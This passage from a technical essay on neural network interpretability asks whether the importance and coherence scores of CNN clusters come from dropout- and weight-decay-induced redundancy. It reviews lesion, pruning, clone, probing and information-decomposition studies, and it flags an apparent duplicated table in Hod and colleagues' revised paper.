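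Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small error that remains under weight decay. The penalty keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, so the network never fits its data perfectly. Each unit turns towards a direction in which it could reduce the remaining error most effectively, and there are only a limited number of these directions. As the weights shrink, the remaining error grows and pulls the units more strongly towards these directions. Many units end up with the same direction, and because the penalty is no larger for several copies than for a single unit, it does not lead training to remove the extra ones.

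The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and a one-dimensional input. The length of training also seems to matter, because the units aligned long after the network had fitted its data. If training stops early, a network may have little condensation despite weight decay.

Xu and colleagues also cite Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (2026), who link weight decay to low-rank weight matrices once training has converged. Xu and colleagues distinguish low rank from condensation. The earlier three-unit layer, where C equals 2A + B, has low rank even though no two of its units are copies of each other.

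Weight decay can also make whole filters inactive in convolutional networks. *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2019) reports that this happens in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU when training combines L2 regularisation or weight decay with an adaptive optimiser, which sets the step size for each weight separately. The resulting sparsity matched or exceeded that of some methods designed to remove filters.

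One cause they identify is that training first produces selective features, which respond to few inputs, and then removes them. A likely reason is that a selective unit receives a training signal only from the few images that activate it, while weight decay shrinks its weights at every step. The equations of Xu and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a unit is inactive on every training image. Its effect on the output then decays exponentially, and its direction never changes.

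This is nearly the opposite of what Wager and colleagues found for dropout, which penalises a rare feature only when it is active. Weight decay may therefore remove some of the most specialised units in a network, while dropout helps preserve them. The two findings come from very different models, so it is uncertain which effect is stronger when a network uses both.

### What this predicts for clusters

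If dropout is the main source of copies, they should be most common in fully connected layers and late convolutional layers. Hod and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clusters contain only convolutional channels, so they exclude the fully connected layers, where dropout should encourage copies most. Important or coherent clusters in the early convolutional layers would be hard to attribute to dropout.

Both kinds of clustering should group copies together. Copies respond alike, so they are connected in the correlation graph. Weight decay penalises copies with separate paths more than copies that share connections, at least without batch normalisation, so the copies that remain should often share neighbours in the weight graph.

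Such clusters should have high visualisation scores, but their importance is harder to predict. Dropout spreads a feature evenly, so losing one of four copies removes a quarter of the signal. If accuracy fell in proportion, the effect measure would be about 1. If the network needed only 40% of the usual signal to recognise a car, it could lose two copies but not three. In the earlier 12-channel example, this gave an effect measure of 1.67.

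Filters silenced by weight decay, by contrast, could be the idle channels that would explain why the network-wide weight clusters of the regularised VGGs have both high Fisher statistics and effect measures below 1.

Training without either regulariser should reduce the number of copies and idle channels, and so lower the cluster scores that depend on them. But Xu and colleagues note that small starting weights can cause condensation even without a regulariser, so an unregularised network may still contain copies. High cluster scores in such a network would rule out the regularisers as the cause, but not redundancy.

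## The comparison of regularised and unregularised networks

If dropout and weight decay produce the copies that make clusters look important and coherent, the scores should be lower in networks trained without regularisation. *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Casper and colleagues, 2021) mentions unregularised versions of its CIFAR-10 VGGs but gives only their accuracy. The February 2022 revision, retitled *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, adds an appendix on redundancy that compares the two kinds of network. Filan includes the same comparison in his thesis.

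### The two sets of networks

Hod and colleagues trained five networks of each kind for 200 epochs with the Adam optimiser. The regularised networks had dropout and an L2 coefficient of 0.0005, and the unregularised ones had neither. The term "unregularised" isn't quite literal, because randomly altering the training images also reduces overfitting, and Hod and colleagues did this too, apparently for both sets. They rotated images by up to 15 degrees, shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height, and flipped some from left to right.

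The unregularised networks had a higher test accuracy (90.3% to 90.9%) than the regularised ones (82.8% to 86.6%). Regularisers are supposed to improve accuracy on new images, so the regularisation used here apparently didn't suit these networks. L2 regularisation may have silenced useful filters, which Mehta and colleagues found it can do when combined with an adaptive optimiser. Because the regularised networks were weaker classifiers, a difference in cluster scores may have more to do with accuracy than with the number of copies.

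### Correlation clusters and weight clusters

Hod and colleagues' first argument doesn't depend on the unregularised networks. If copies were the only reason that clusters score well, correlation clusters should score higher than weight clusters, because the former should group more copies together. Hod and colleagues find no reliable difference between their scores.

Their description of the scores is accurate for the study as a whole. Each network allows two like-for-like comparisons between weight clusters and correlation clusters, one for network-wide clustering and one for layer-by-layer clustering. For importance, the weight clusters have the higher Fisher statistic in six of the ten comparisons. For the visualisation score, correlation clusters are ahead in four of the eight comparisons from the MNIST and ImageNet networks and weight clusters in the other four, and the gap never exceeds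 0.22.

The regularised VGGs are very different. Each cell below gives the Fisher statistic and the effect measure for their visualisation scores, with three different numbers of clusters.

| Clustering | 8 clusters | 12 clusters | 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.87 / 1.01 | 1.59 / 0.96 | 1.46 / 0.87 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 0.83 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.01 |
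| Correlations, whole network | 2.61 / 1.35 | 2.60 / 1.36 | 2.34 / 1.33 |
| Correlations, layer by layer | 2.72 / 1.36 | 2.73 / 1.36 | 2.67 / 1.38 |

In the networks trained with dropout and weight decay, the correlation clusters score far higher in every column, as the redundancy explanation predicts. Hod and colleagues themselves expect these networks to contain more redundancy than unregularised ones. An average over all the networks obscures the results for the regularised ones, where the argument matters most.

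Part of the gap could be circular, since the algorithm grouped these channels because they respond together. But it did the same in the MNIST and ImageNet networks, where correlation clusters have no consistent advantage, so circularity alone can't explain why the gap is so large here. The way Hod and colleagues optimised the images can't explain it either, because they used the same weak safeguards for the MNIST networks, where no such gap appeared. The clustering also can't merely have separated strong channels from weak ones, because that would give some clusters high scores and others low ones, and the concave formula would then normally bring the effect measure below 1.

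In these VGGs, channels that respond together on photographs also respond together on an optimised image. This would happen if the channels were copies of one another, or if they formed large families of closely related detectors. If they are copies, the regularisers need not be the cause. The VGG architecture was developed for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, and may have more channels than it needs to sort tiny pictures into ten classes.

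The same correlation clusters have no such advantage in importance. Their effect measures are 0.93 and 0.96, so removing one typically does no more damage than removing a random group. This does not rule out copies, because a cluster of copies is no more important than any other group of its size if accuracy falls in proportion to the lost signal. The first argument relies on redundancy raising both proxies, but redundancy raises importance only under certain conditions.

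The argument is therefore somewhat persuasive for the ImageNet networks, where weight clusters are at least as coherent as correlation clusters, but very weak for the regularised VGGs.

### Scores with and without the regularisers

The second argument relies on the unregularised networks. Filan reasons that dropout encourages a network to store the same information in several units, and that L2 regularisation encourages each unit to depend on many units in the preceding layer. Networks trained without either should therefore contain less redundancy. If redundancy explained the results, the clusters in these networks should score lower on importance and coherence, but Filan and his co-authors find that they score higher "in many instances".

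The figures below come from their table of lesion results. Each cell gives the Fisher statistic and then the effect measure. The unregularised figures need some caution, because they also appear in another table under a different heading. The next few paragraphs take them at face value.

| Clustering | Importance, regularised | Importance, unregularised | Class range, regularised | Class range, unregularised |
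|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.27 / 1.03 | 2.12 / 0.41 | 1.13 / 1.00 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 1.15 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.99 | 1.27 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 1.04 |
| Correlations, whole network | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.48 / 1.03 | 0.97 / 0.68 | 1.25 / 1.02 |
| Correlations, layer by layer | 1.56 / 0.96 | 1.76 / 1.05 | 1.03 / 0.70 | 1.17 / 1.08 |

All eight effect measures are higher without the regularisers, but the Fisher statistics, which Hod and colleagues treat as their main result, are higher only for correlation clusters. For weight clusters the Fisher statistics are lower without the regularisers, and in one case the importance statistic drops to 0.94, slightly below what random groups would produce. "Many instances" fairly describes 12 comparisons out of 16, but the pattern depends on which summary is used and on the kind of cluster.

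The advantage over random groups is also small. An effect measure of 1.03 to 1.05 means that removing a cluster does roughly 7% to 10% more damage than removing a random group.

Still, three of the four clusterings yield unusually important groups in networks that had neither dropout nor weight decay, so the regularisers can't be the whole reason that such groups exist. To conclude that redundancy isn't the whole reason either, one would also have to know that the unregularised networks contain fewer copies.

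### What the second argument assumes

Hod and colleagues infer the difference in redundancy from the training recipe rather than measuring it. They already had a rough indicator, because building the correlation graph requires the correlation between every pair of channels. Comparing the graph's average edge weight in the two sets of networks would at least have shown whether channels respond more alike under regularisation.

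The inference is reasonable for dropout, although element-wise dropout gives a convolutional network only a weak incentive to copy channels. Filan's reasoning about L2 regularisation is less convincing, because L2 regularisation can encourage a unit to depend on many inputs even if they are not copies of each other. Suppose a unit needs a total input of 1 and can take it from two channels, each with an activation of 1. Taking it all from one channel requires a squared weight of 1, while taking half from each requires only 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, so L2 regularisation favours using both. If the channels are copies, the unit computes the same thing either way. But if one detects tyres and the other windscreens, the unit now responds to a combination of two features, and neither channel is redundant.

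Hod and colleagues removed both regularisers at once, so the comparison also can't show which of them changed a score. A full test would need networks trained with neither regulariser, with dropout alone, with L2 alone and with both. In his work on the normalised cut, Filan reports VGGs trained in all four ways, but gives no lesion results for those with a single regulariser.

L2 and dropout appear to change the distribution of connection strengths in opposite directions, with dropout having much the larger effect. In the shuffled versions of the unpruned VGGs, which keep only that distribution, L2 alone lowered the average n-cut from 3.82 to 2.10, while dropout raised it to more than 8, with or without L2. The two regularisers might also have opposite effects on the number of copies, and comparing networks trained with both to networks trained with neither would show only the net effect.

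#### Spread among clusters

The higher effect measures could arise without any change in the clusters' average importance. Suppose half the clusters in a regularised network do 1.8 times as much damage as random groups and the other half do 0.2 times as much. In an unregularised network, the two halves do 1.1 and 0.9 times as much. The average is 1 in both networks, but the effect measure is 0.81 in the first and just under 1 in the second, because variation between clusters lowers it. These nearly match the published values for layer-by-layer weight clusters, 0.81 and 0.99.

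The standard errors also fit this explanation. For importance, they range from 0.030 to 0.066 in the regularised networks, about ten times the 0.003 to 0.007 in the unregularised ones. If the number of clusters is similar, the scores of individual clusters must vary about ten times as much under regularisation. In the invented example the ratio is 9.5. Silent filters could cause some of this variation, since removing a cluster of them has no effect.

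#### Importance and the number of copies

Even a real rise in average importance wouldn't show that there are fewer copies. In the 12-channel layer, the effect measure was 1.99 when each cluster held a complete set of copies, and zero when two clusters shared each set. Dropout might produce so many copies that they spread across several clusters, making each cluster dispensable. Without dropout, the copies might be few enough to fit in one cluster, and removing that cluster would do serious damage. Importance would rise as redundancy fell, but the important clusters would still consist of copies.

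The two arguments also conflict. According to the first, redundancy should make correlation clusters more important than weight clusters. The published figures show this pattern in the unregularised VGGs, where the Fisher statistics are 1.48 and 1.76 for correlation clusters and 1.27 and 0.94 for weight clusters. The results for the regularised VGGs are mixed. So the first argument's sign of copies appears in the networks that, according to the second, have few copies. Dropping the assumption that redundancy makes correlation clusters more important would resolve the conflict, but the first argument depends on that assumption.

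### The same figures in two tables

A second table in the appendix gives visualisation scores and output entropy. Its regularised rows agree with the results elsewhere in the study, but its unregularised rows repeat those of the lesion table. The importance figures reappear as visualisation scores and the class-range figures as entropies. The eight Fisher statistics, eight effect measures and eight standard errors are all the same, except that one effect measure is 1.0424 instead of 1.042.

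Lesions and optimised images are separate experiments, so this can only be a copying error. It appears in the revised paper of February 2022 and again in Filan's thesis two years later. The captions of both tables also wrongly describe the results as covering 8, 12 and 16 clusters. The tables have only one set of figures for each condition, and the regularised figures are those for 16 clusters.

One of the two comparisons is therefore missing from both documents. Several details suggest that the lesion table is wrong and that the lesion results for the unregularised networks are missing, rather than the visualisation results.

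The standard errors are the main sign that the effect measures reported for the unregularised VGGs may be in the wrong columns. In the importance column, these networks have standard errors of 0.003 to 0.007. No other importance effect measure in the study has one below 0.014, while those for the visualisation score run from 0.002 to 0.016, so the disputed figures look like visualisation scores. In the second column, the disputed standard errors are 0.010 to 0.015. In the other networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they are 0.021 to 0.045 for class range and 0.007 to 0.021 for entropy, so these figures look like entropy.

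The extra digit is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Someone copying 1.0424 into the lesion table could easily have shortened it to 1.042 to match the other entries, but copying 1.042 into the visualisation table wouldn't add a fourth decimal place.

The figures could still be real lesion results. A network that was never trained with units missing might collapse when it loses almost any group of them. Accuracy can fall by at most about 81 points, from about 91% to the 10% expected from guessing. If removing a random group lowered accuracy by 75 points on average, a cluster could score at most 2 × 81/(81 + 75) ≈ 1.04. Every effect measure would then be close to 1 and vary very little. The raw falls in accuracy would show whether this happened, but the tables contain only ranks and ratios.

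The comparison means something quite different if the figures are visualisation scores. In the unregularised VGGs, a single image would then excite correlation clusters only about 7% to 10% more strongly than random groups, compared with about twice as strongly in the regularised ones. The Fisher statistics would fall from 2.34 to 1.48 for network-wide correlation clusters and from 2.67 to 1.76 for layer-by-layer ones, while those for weight clusters would change much less. One would expect this if dropout and weight decay had produced many duplicate neurons in the regularised networks, and if correlation clusters found them well.

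On that reading, the second argument would lose its evidence on importance, and the evidence on coherence would largely count against it. Without the regularisers, some coherence would remain, since 1.48 and 1.76 are still well above 0.98, but much of the exceptional coherence of the regularised VGGs would disappear.

Correct figures may exist outside the paper and the thesis. If not, someone would have to train a few unregularised VGGs again, lesion their clusters and report the falls in accuracy before converting them into ratios.

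## Telling redundant from specialised units by their activity

Hod and colleagues used the training method to infer which of their networks contained more redundancy. Researchers can also measure redundancy by running a trained network on many images, recording every unit's activations and checking how well some units predict others. This requires neither lesions nor optimised images. But the tests detect different kinds of redundancy, and some can misclassify specialised units as redundant.

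### Correlation between two units

The simplest test is the Pearson correlation, r, between two units' activations. The best linear prediction of one unit from the other leaves a fraction 1 − r² of its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) unexplained. Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained.

The next layer may depend on that remainder. In a constructed example, one unit outputs s + t and another outputs s − t, where s is the brightness of the image, with a variance of 9.5, and t is an independent tyre signal, with a variance of 0.5. The correlation between the units is (9.5 − 0.5)/10 = 0.9. A later unit that subtracts the second from the first receives 2t, which contains only the tyre signal. If either unit were missing, the tyre signal would be mixed with brightness that has 19 times its variance.

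Like the correlation graph, a pairwise test can miss redundancy that involves more than two units, and the problem grows with the number of units involved. If a unit adds up the outputs of 16 independent units with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 1/√16 = 0.25, although the 16 together determine it exactly.

Casper and colleagues examined these correlations in the last convolutional layer of AlexNets, an early type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 without any explicit regulariser. They varied the networks' width and the size of the random starting weights. The channels of wider networks were only slightly more correlated than those of narrow ones with one choice of starting weights, but much more correlated with another. The starting weights can therefore affect how similar units become, even without dropout or weight decay.

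### Counting independent dimensions

The rank of a layer's activation table, which gives the number of non-redundant units, does account for such combinations. For a convolutional layer, Casper and colleagues treat each channel as a unit and each position in its grid as a separate example.

Small irregularities would make almost every real unit count as independent, so Casper and colleagues use principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of units that varies most across the examples, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They count how many of these components they need to explain 95% of the layer's variance. If a layer of 64 channels needs 20, they count 44 channels as redundant.

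This count describes the layer as a whole, not its individual units. If three units carry a, b and a + b, any one of them can be removed without losing information, but the other two are then both needed. No particular unit is therefore the redundant one, and the count can't be used to label the members of a cluster individually.

Ranks can still describe a cluster as a whole. Subtracting the cluster's rank from its number of units gives the redundancy inside it. Subtracting the rank of the layer without the cluster from the rank of the whole layer gives the number of dimensions that only the cluster supplies. For the invented groups of eight channels introduced earlier, the results are:

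| The eight channels | Redundant units inside the cluster | Dimensions that only the cluster supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Eight different car parts, which no other channel detects | 0 | 8 |
| Eight tyre detectors, with none elsewhere | 7 | 1 |
| Eight tyre detectors, with many more elsewhere in the layer | 7 | 0 |
| Eight unrelated features, one channel each | 0 | 8 |

The two figures distinguish copies from different detectors and show whether further copies exist outside the cluster. But they are the same for the car parts and the unrelated features, because rank does not depend on what a feature is for. The activations that Hod and colleagues recorded for their correlation graph would be enough to estimate both figures for each cluster.

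Counting principal components can also mislead because it uses variance as a measure of importance. Suppose three independent units have variances of 50, 46 and 4. Two components explain 96% of the total, so the 95% rule counts one unit as redundant, although none of them can be reconstructed from the other two. If the next layer gives the third unit a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, the third unit's contribution has a variance of 400, compared with 96 for the other two combined. Casper and colleagues found similar trends when they left up to 15% of the variance unexplained, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because a looser rule ignores even more of the weak activity.

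### Copies that cannot be removed

To separate redundancy from prunability, Casper and colleagues start from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activities u and output weights θ, so that its output is θ · u. They then double the number of units in three ways, none of which changes the output:

| Units added | Weights of the original units | Weights of the added units | Are the added units redundant? | Are they prunable? |
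|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of u | θ | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| New units, uncorrelated with u and with each other | θ | 0 | No | Yes |
| Copies of u | (θ + b)/2 | (θ − b)/2 | Yes | No, if b is large |

They call the third construction "weight balancing". The earlier pair of copies, with weights of 50.5 and −49.5, is the case where θ = 1 and b = 100. Removing an added copy changes the output by (b − θ)/2 times its activation, so the damage grows with b even though the pair's combined contribution stays the same.

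Weight decay would heavily penalise such a pair. The squares of 50.5 and −49.5 add up to about 5,000, whereas two copies with weights of 0.5 each give the same output with a sum of squares of 0.5. Dropout also discourages such pairs, because dropping either copy would change the output greatly. Weight balancing is therefore more of a concern for unregularised networks, although Casper and colleagues present it as a possibility and not as something they observed in a trained network.

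### Redundancy and network width

In the same study, Casper and colleagues investigated why very wide networks don't perform worse than narrow ones, even though they have many more weights to overfit with. They trained networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their normal width. They used AlexNets and ResNet56 networks for CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and Inception-v3 networks for ImageNet, and small fully connected networks for synthetic data. The widest Inception networks were too large for their hardware, so they widened a single layer instead.

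To measure prunability, they switched off more and more random units until 20% of the network's answers had changed. In convolutional layers, they switched off individual positions instead of whole channels. Neighbouring positions often carry similar information, so this test probably makes convolutional layers look more prunable than switching off whole channels would.

They summarise growth as the average factor by which a count rises when the network's width doubles. A factor of 2 means the count grows in proportion to the width, as they expect in an untrained network. In nearly every experiment, the numbers of both prunable and redundant units grew by a factor of more than 2. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. The numbers of non-prunable and non-redundant units also grew with width, but by a factor of less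 than 2.

Width alone doesn't guarantee this. Casper and colleagues describe a task in which the first input always equals the parity of the others (whether the number of ones among them is odd). With three other inputs, a network can use one hidden unit to copy the answer from the first input. It can also compute the answer from the other three with eight hidden units, all of which are needed because each detects a different one of the eight possible patterns.

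Redundancy also doesn't depend on the data having comprehensible features. In networks that memorised randomly labelled images, the number of redundant units more than doubled with each doubling of width, as it did with correct labels.

The result most relevant to clusters comes from Casper and colleagues, who trained AlexNets on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation (random changes to the training images), dropout, weight decay, all three, or none. These explicit regularisers had only modest effects on how the numbers of prunable and redundant units grew with network width. The starting weights had a clearer effect. Some favoured prunable units and others favoured redundant ones.

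This finding weakens the second argument against redundancy as the whole explanation of cluster scores. That argument depends on networks trained without dropout and weight decay containing fewer copies. (Casper is an author of both studies.) If the regularisers made as little difference in the VGGs, the unregularised networks would have nearly as many redundant units as the regularised ones, and high cluster scores in them would be little evidence against that explanation. But the finding is about how the number of redundant units grows with width, and a regulariser could raise that number by the same factor at every width without changing the growth rate. Casper and colleagues also averaged over all layers, which could conceal opposite changes in different layers.

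### Groups of units that repeat one another

Doimo and colleagues found a much clearer effect of weight decay with their random groups of units from the last hidden layer. They call a group that is large enough to replace the whole layer a clone. A clone needed about 100 of 512 units in the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, about 50 of 512 in a network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, and about 200 of 1,024 in a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

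Each clone is a group of units that carries the same information as the other clones, with slightly different noise. The individual units don't need exact copies elsewhere. Averaging over several clones therefore reduces the noise, as averaging repeated measurements does. The part of the test error that a wider layer can still remove is proportional to one over the square root of the number of units, so four times as many units halve it.

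To test the effect of regularisation, Doimo and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. The test error of random groups no longer followed the square-root rule. When they reconstructed the layer from a random group, the errors for different units remained correlated throughout training. Independent noise would not produce these correlations, so the groups must have been missing features that other units carried. A second architecture showed the same pattern.

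Many units in such a network could still be linearly redundant by the 95% rule, because the missing features might account for little of the variance. This may be why Casper and colleagues saw only a modest effect of weight decay. They also averaged over layers, whereas Doimo and colleagues looked only at the last hidden layer.

The CIFAR-10 networks with clones had the same weight decay coefficient, 0.0005, as the regularised VGGs of Hod and colleagues, but that doesn't show that those VGGs contained clones. In one network that Doimo and colleagues followed through training, the reconstruction errors became less correlated until about epoch 160, when the full network fitted its training images perfectly. Over the next 20 epochs, random groups also reached a perfect fit. A network that never fits its training images perfectly should not have complete clones. The regularised VGGs classified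 at most 86.6% of test images correctly, so it is uncertain how well they fitted their training images.

ImageNet provides a test of this condition. Doimo and colleagues trained a ResNet50 with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, four times the usual number, and it still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Even a random half of these units could not reconstruct the whole layer the way clones can. If the same is true of VGG-16, complete duplicate sets probably do not explain why its clusters are important. However, VGG-16 has a different architecture, and its clusters are in the convolutional layers.

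### Random subsets with a new classifier

A weaker form of redundancy does appear in networks trained on ImageNet. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took random subsets of units from the last hidden layers of pretrained networks. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on each subset for a different task. On CIFAR-10, a probe using 20% of the units in a ResNet50's last hidden layer came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe using the full layer.

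The number of units that are redundant in this sense depends on the task. The table shows the share of units that Nanda and colleagues could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Pretrained network | Units in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 102 kinds of flower | 37 breeds of pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
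| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

A unit that is not needed to tell cars from birds may therefore help to tell one flower from another. As Nanda and colleagues removed more units, accuracy within a task also fell mainly in a few classes, which suggests that the layer stores the information for those classes in fewer places.

This test is more lenient than that of Doimo and colleagues, who kept the network's own output weights. A new probe can use information in a subset that those fixed weights could not. The two results for ResNet50 are compatible because a random subset can contain enough information for a decent classifier without fully replacing the layer.

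The researchers also trained eight ResNet50 networks with dropout in the last hidden layer, at rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and another with DeCov, a penalty on correlations between units. They expected both methods to spread information more widely, but neither made much difference. The layer's width did matter, since in a version of ResNet50 with only eight units in its last hidden layer, the probe needed about 90% of them.

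The lack of a visible effect is surprising, because dropout should encourage copies most in a layer of this kind, and it does produce near-copies in small networks. A layer of 2,048 units may already spread its information so widely that additional copies hardly change how well a random subset performs. Alternatively, dropout may mostly change how units share information, without turning them into copies.

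Nanda and colleagues also found that random subsets of more than about 20% of a layer's units did about as well as the same number of leading principal components. The components with the least variance did much worse than random units. This is some evidence that low-variance directions in these networks tend to carry less useful information than high-variance ones. The comparison uses averages, so it doesn't rule out that some individual low-variance units matter a great deal.

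### Partial information decomposition

Mutual information captures relations of any kind, while correlation and rank detect only linear ones. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, a unit that reveals the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information about the toss. For an image classifier, the target Y could be the image's class.

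Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two units X₁ and X₂ carry about a target into four parts. Redundant information is available from either unit, and each unit may also hold unique information that the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both together. The parts must satisfy three equations:

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

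I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The first three rows below are the pure cases. In the third, the target is the exclusive-or of two independent bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither bit alone provides any information about the target, but together they determine it.

| What the units hold | Target | Bits from X₁ | Bits from X₂ | Bits from both | Parts |
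|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same bit | That bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 redundant |
| Two separate bits | Both bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 unique to each |
| Two separate bits | Their exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 synergistic |
| A shared bit, plus a separate bit each | The shared bit and the exclusive-or of the separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 redundant, 1 synergistic |

The second and fourth rows have the same three mutual informations, although only the fourth contains a copied bit. The mutual informations can't distinguish the two cases because they give only three equations for four unknowns. As *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains, classical information theory lacks the further definition needed to determine the unknowns, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

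According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), redundancy is commonly defined as the minimum mutual information, which is the smaller of the two units' individual informations. In the second row, this definition gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, although the units hold independent bits and neither can replace the other. It could also hide specialisation. If a tyre detector and a beak detector each carried 0.3 bits about the class, all 0.3 bits would count as redundant and neither detector would have any unique information.

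Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a different definition in 2014, which *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses. The unique information of X₁ is the smallest amount that X₁ adds to X₂ across all the ways the two units could vary together while each keeps its own relation to the target. This definition gives the expected answer in all four rows. Any study that reports redundancy in bits has to specify its definition, because the same activations can give entirely different results under different definitions.

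#### Decomposing small layers

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, applied the method to whole layers, using a third definition of redundancy. With more than two units, the parts include, for example, information available either from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together. Five units have 7,579 parts and six have more than 7.8 million, so a full decomposition is feasible only for layers of up to five units.

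They therefore built two classifiers with five-neuron layers, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. They also limited each neuron in these layers to a few activation levels, usually eight. Otherwise almost every image would produce a unique pattern of activations, and the mutual information would be infinite or constant.

Representational complexity, a single number calculated from the parts, is the average number of neurons one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the class. It fell during training and from one layer to the next. In the CIFAR-10 network it ended close to its minimum of 1, so most of the information was available from single neurons.

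But this number is 1 both when each neuron recognises a different class and when all five neurons are identical, because in either case one neuron is enough to obtain any piece of information. Distinguishing specialisation from redundancy therefore requires looking at the individual parts.

Sampling five units from a wide layer can also mislead. Ehrlich and colleagues warn that information that seems to require several sampled units together may also be available from a single unit outside the sample. Sampling can also make information seem unique to one unit. A tyre detector, for example, looks unique in any sample that leaves out its copies.

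#### Measures for larger layers

*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the choice of definition and the limit of five units by calculating only two averages. The degree of redundancy is the sum of the information each unit carries alone, divided by the total information in the layer. The degree of vulnerability is the sum of the information lost when each unit alone is removed, divided by the same total.

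The degree of redundancy is 2 for the copied bit, 1 for the separate bits and 0 for the exclusive-or. The degree of vulnerability is 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The fourth case scores 1 on both, the same as the separate bits, because the two averages use only ordinary mutual information.

With three or more units, vulnerability and the degree of redundancy no longer determine each other. Suppose three units hold bit a, bit b and their exclusive-or, and the target is the pair (a, b). Any two units determine the target, so the vulnerability is 0, while the degree of redundancy is 3/2 = 1.5. Protecting both bits with copies would take four units (a, a, b and b) and give a degree of redundancy of 2. Information can therefore survive the loss of any one unit even if no unit has a copy.

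Dropout seems to produce this kind of protection. Gutknecht and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of five neurons each. In some versions, they switched off one random neuron in a chosen layer on every training pass. This reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold, while the degree of redundancy rose only moderately in the first of the three layers. The neurons could compensate for one another's loss without being much more like copies. But a five-neuron layer has little room for copies, so the result might differ in a layer with hundreds of channels.

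The two averages can also be calculated for much larger layers. Gutknecht and colleagues analysed layers with up to 2,048 activations in a convolutional network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces, and found a vulnerability of practically zero in every layer. But they counted each position of a channel separately, so a whole channel could still be indispensable.

For the clusters of Hod and colleagues, a decomposition with two sources, the cluster and the rest of its layer, might be enough. The unique information of the cluster would then be the information about the class that only its channels provide, and the redundant information would be what other channels also provide. These quantities are hard to estimate. Eight channels with eight activation levels each can form 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, different patterns, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. Many images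 would therefore have a unique pattern, and the cluster would seem to identify their class perfectly even if its channels were nearly useless.

Even an exact estimate would describe only what an ideal decoder could recover from the activations. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that a trained network's fixed weights may not be able to use the information that remains after a neuron is lost, so accuracy can fall even when the other neurons contain all the information the lost one did.

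## Telling redundant from specialised units by intervention

To find out which information a trained network uses, researchers change the activity of chosen units and observe the effect on the output. The most common intervention is to lesion one unit at a time. Its results are also the easiest to misread, because lesioning one of several units that carry the same information may do no damage.

### Lesions of single units

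Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are more important than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

A channel with an average activation of 3 on cars and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A channel that is active for only one class scores 1.

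They then lesioned each unit and measured the change in the network's loss on test images. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a unit's selectivity was almost uncorrelated with this change (Spearman correlation 0.095). In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so lesioning more selective channels tended to increase the loss less, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective channels were also no more important than others.

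Many highly selective units in the MNIST network could be removed with little effect. These units might be useless, or each might have a copy, and removing one unit at a time can't distinguish between the two. The selectivity measure also covers only classes, so a curve detector that every class uses would score close to 0, however specialised it is in curves.

Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network trained with dropout could become robust to it by copying information into several units, but that training would encourage only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. The network should then tolerate lesions only up to about that rate. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some with correct labels and others with random labels, and lesioned increasing numbers of randomly chosen units.

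All the networks kept most of their training accuracy until the share of lesioned units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy soon fell in the networks that had memorised random labels. Networks trained on correct labels were much more robust, and about equally so at all three dropout rates. The predicted limit therefore appeared only in the networks trained on random labels. Morcos and colleagues proposed copying as an explanation but did not count copies.

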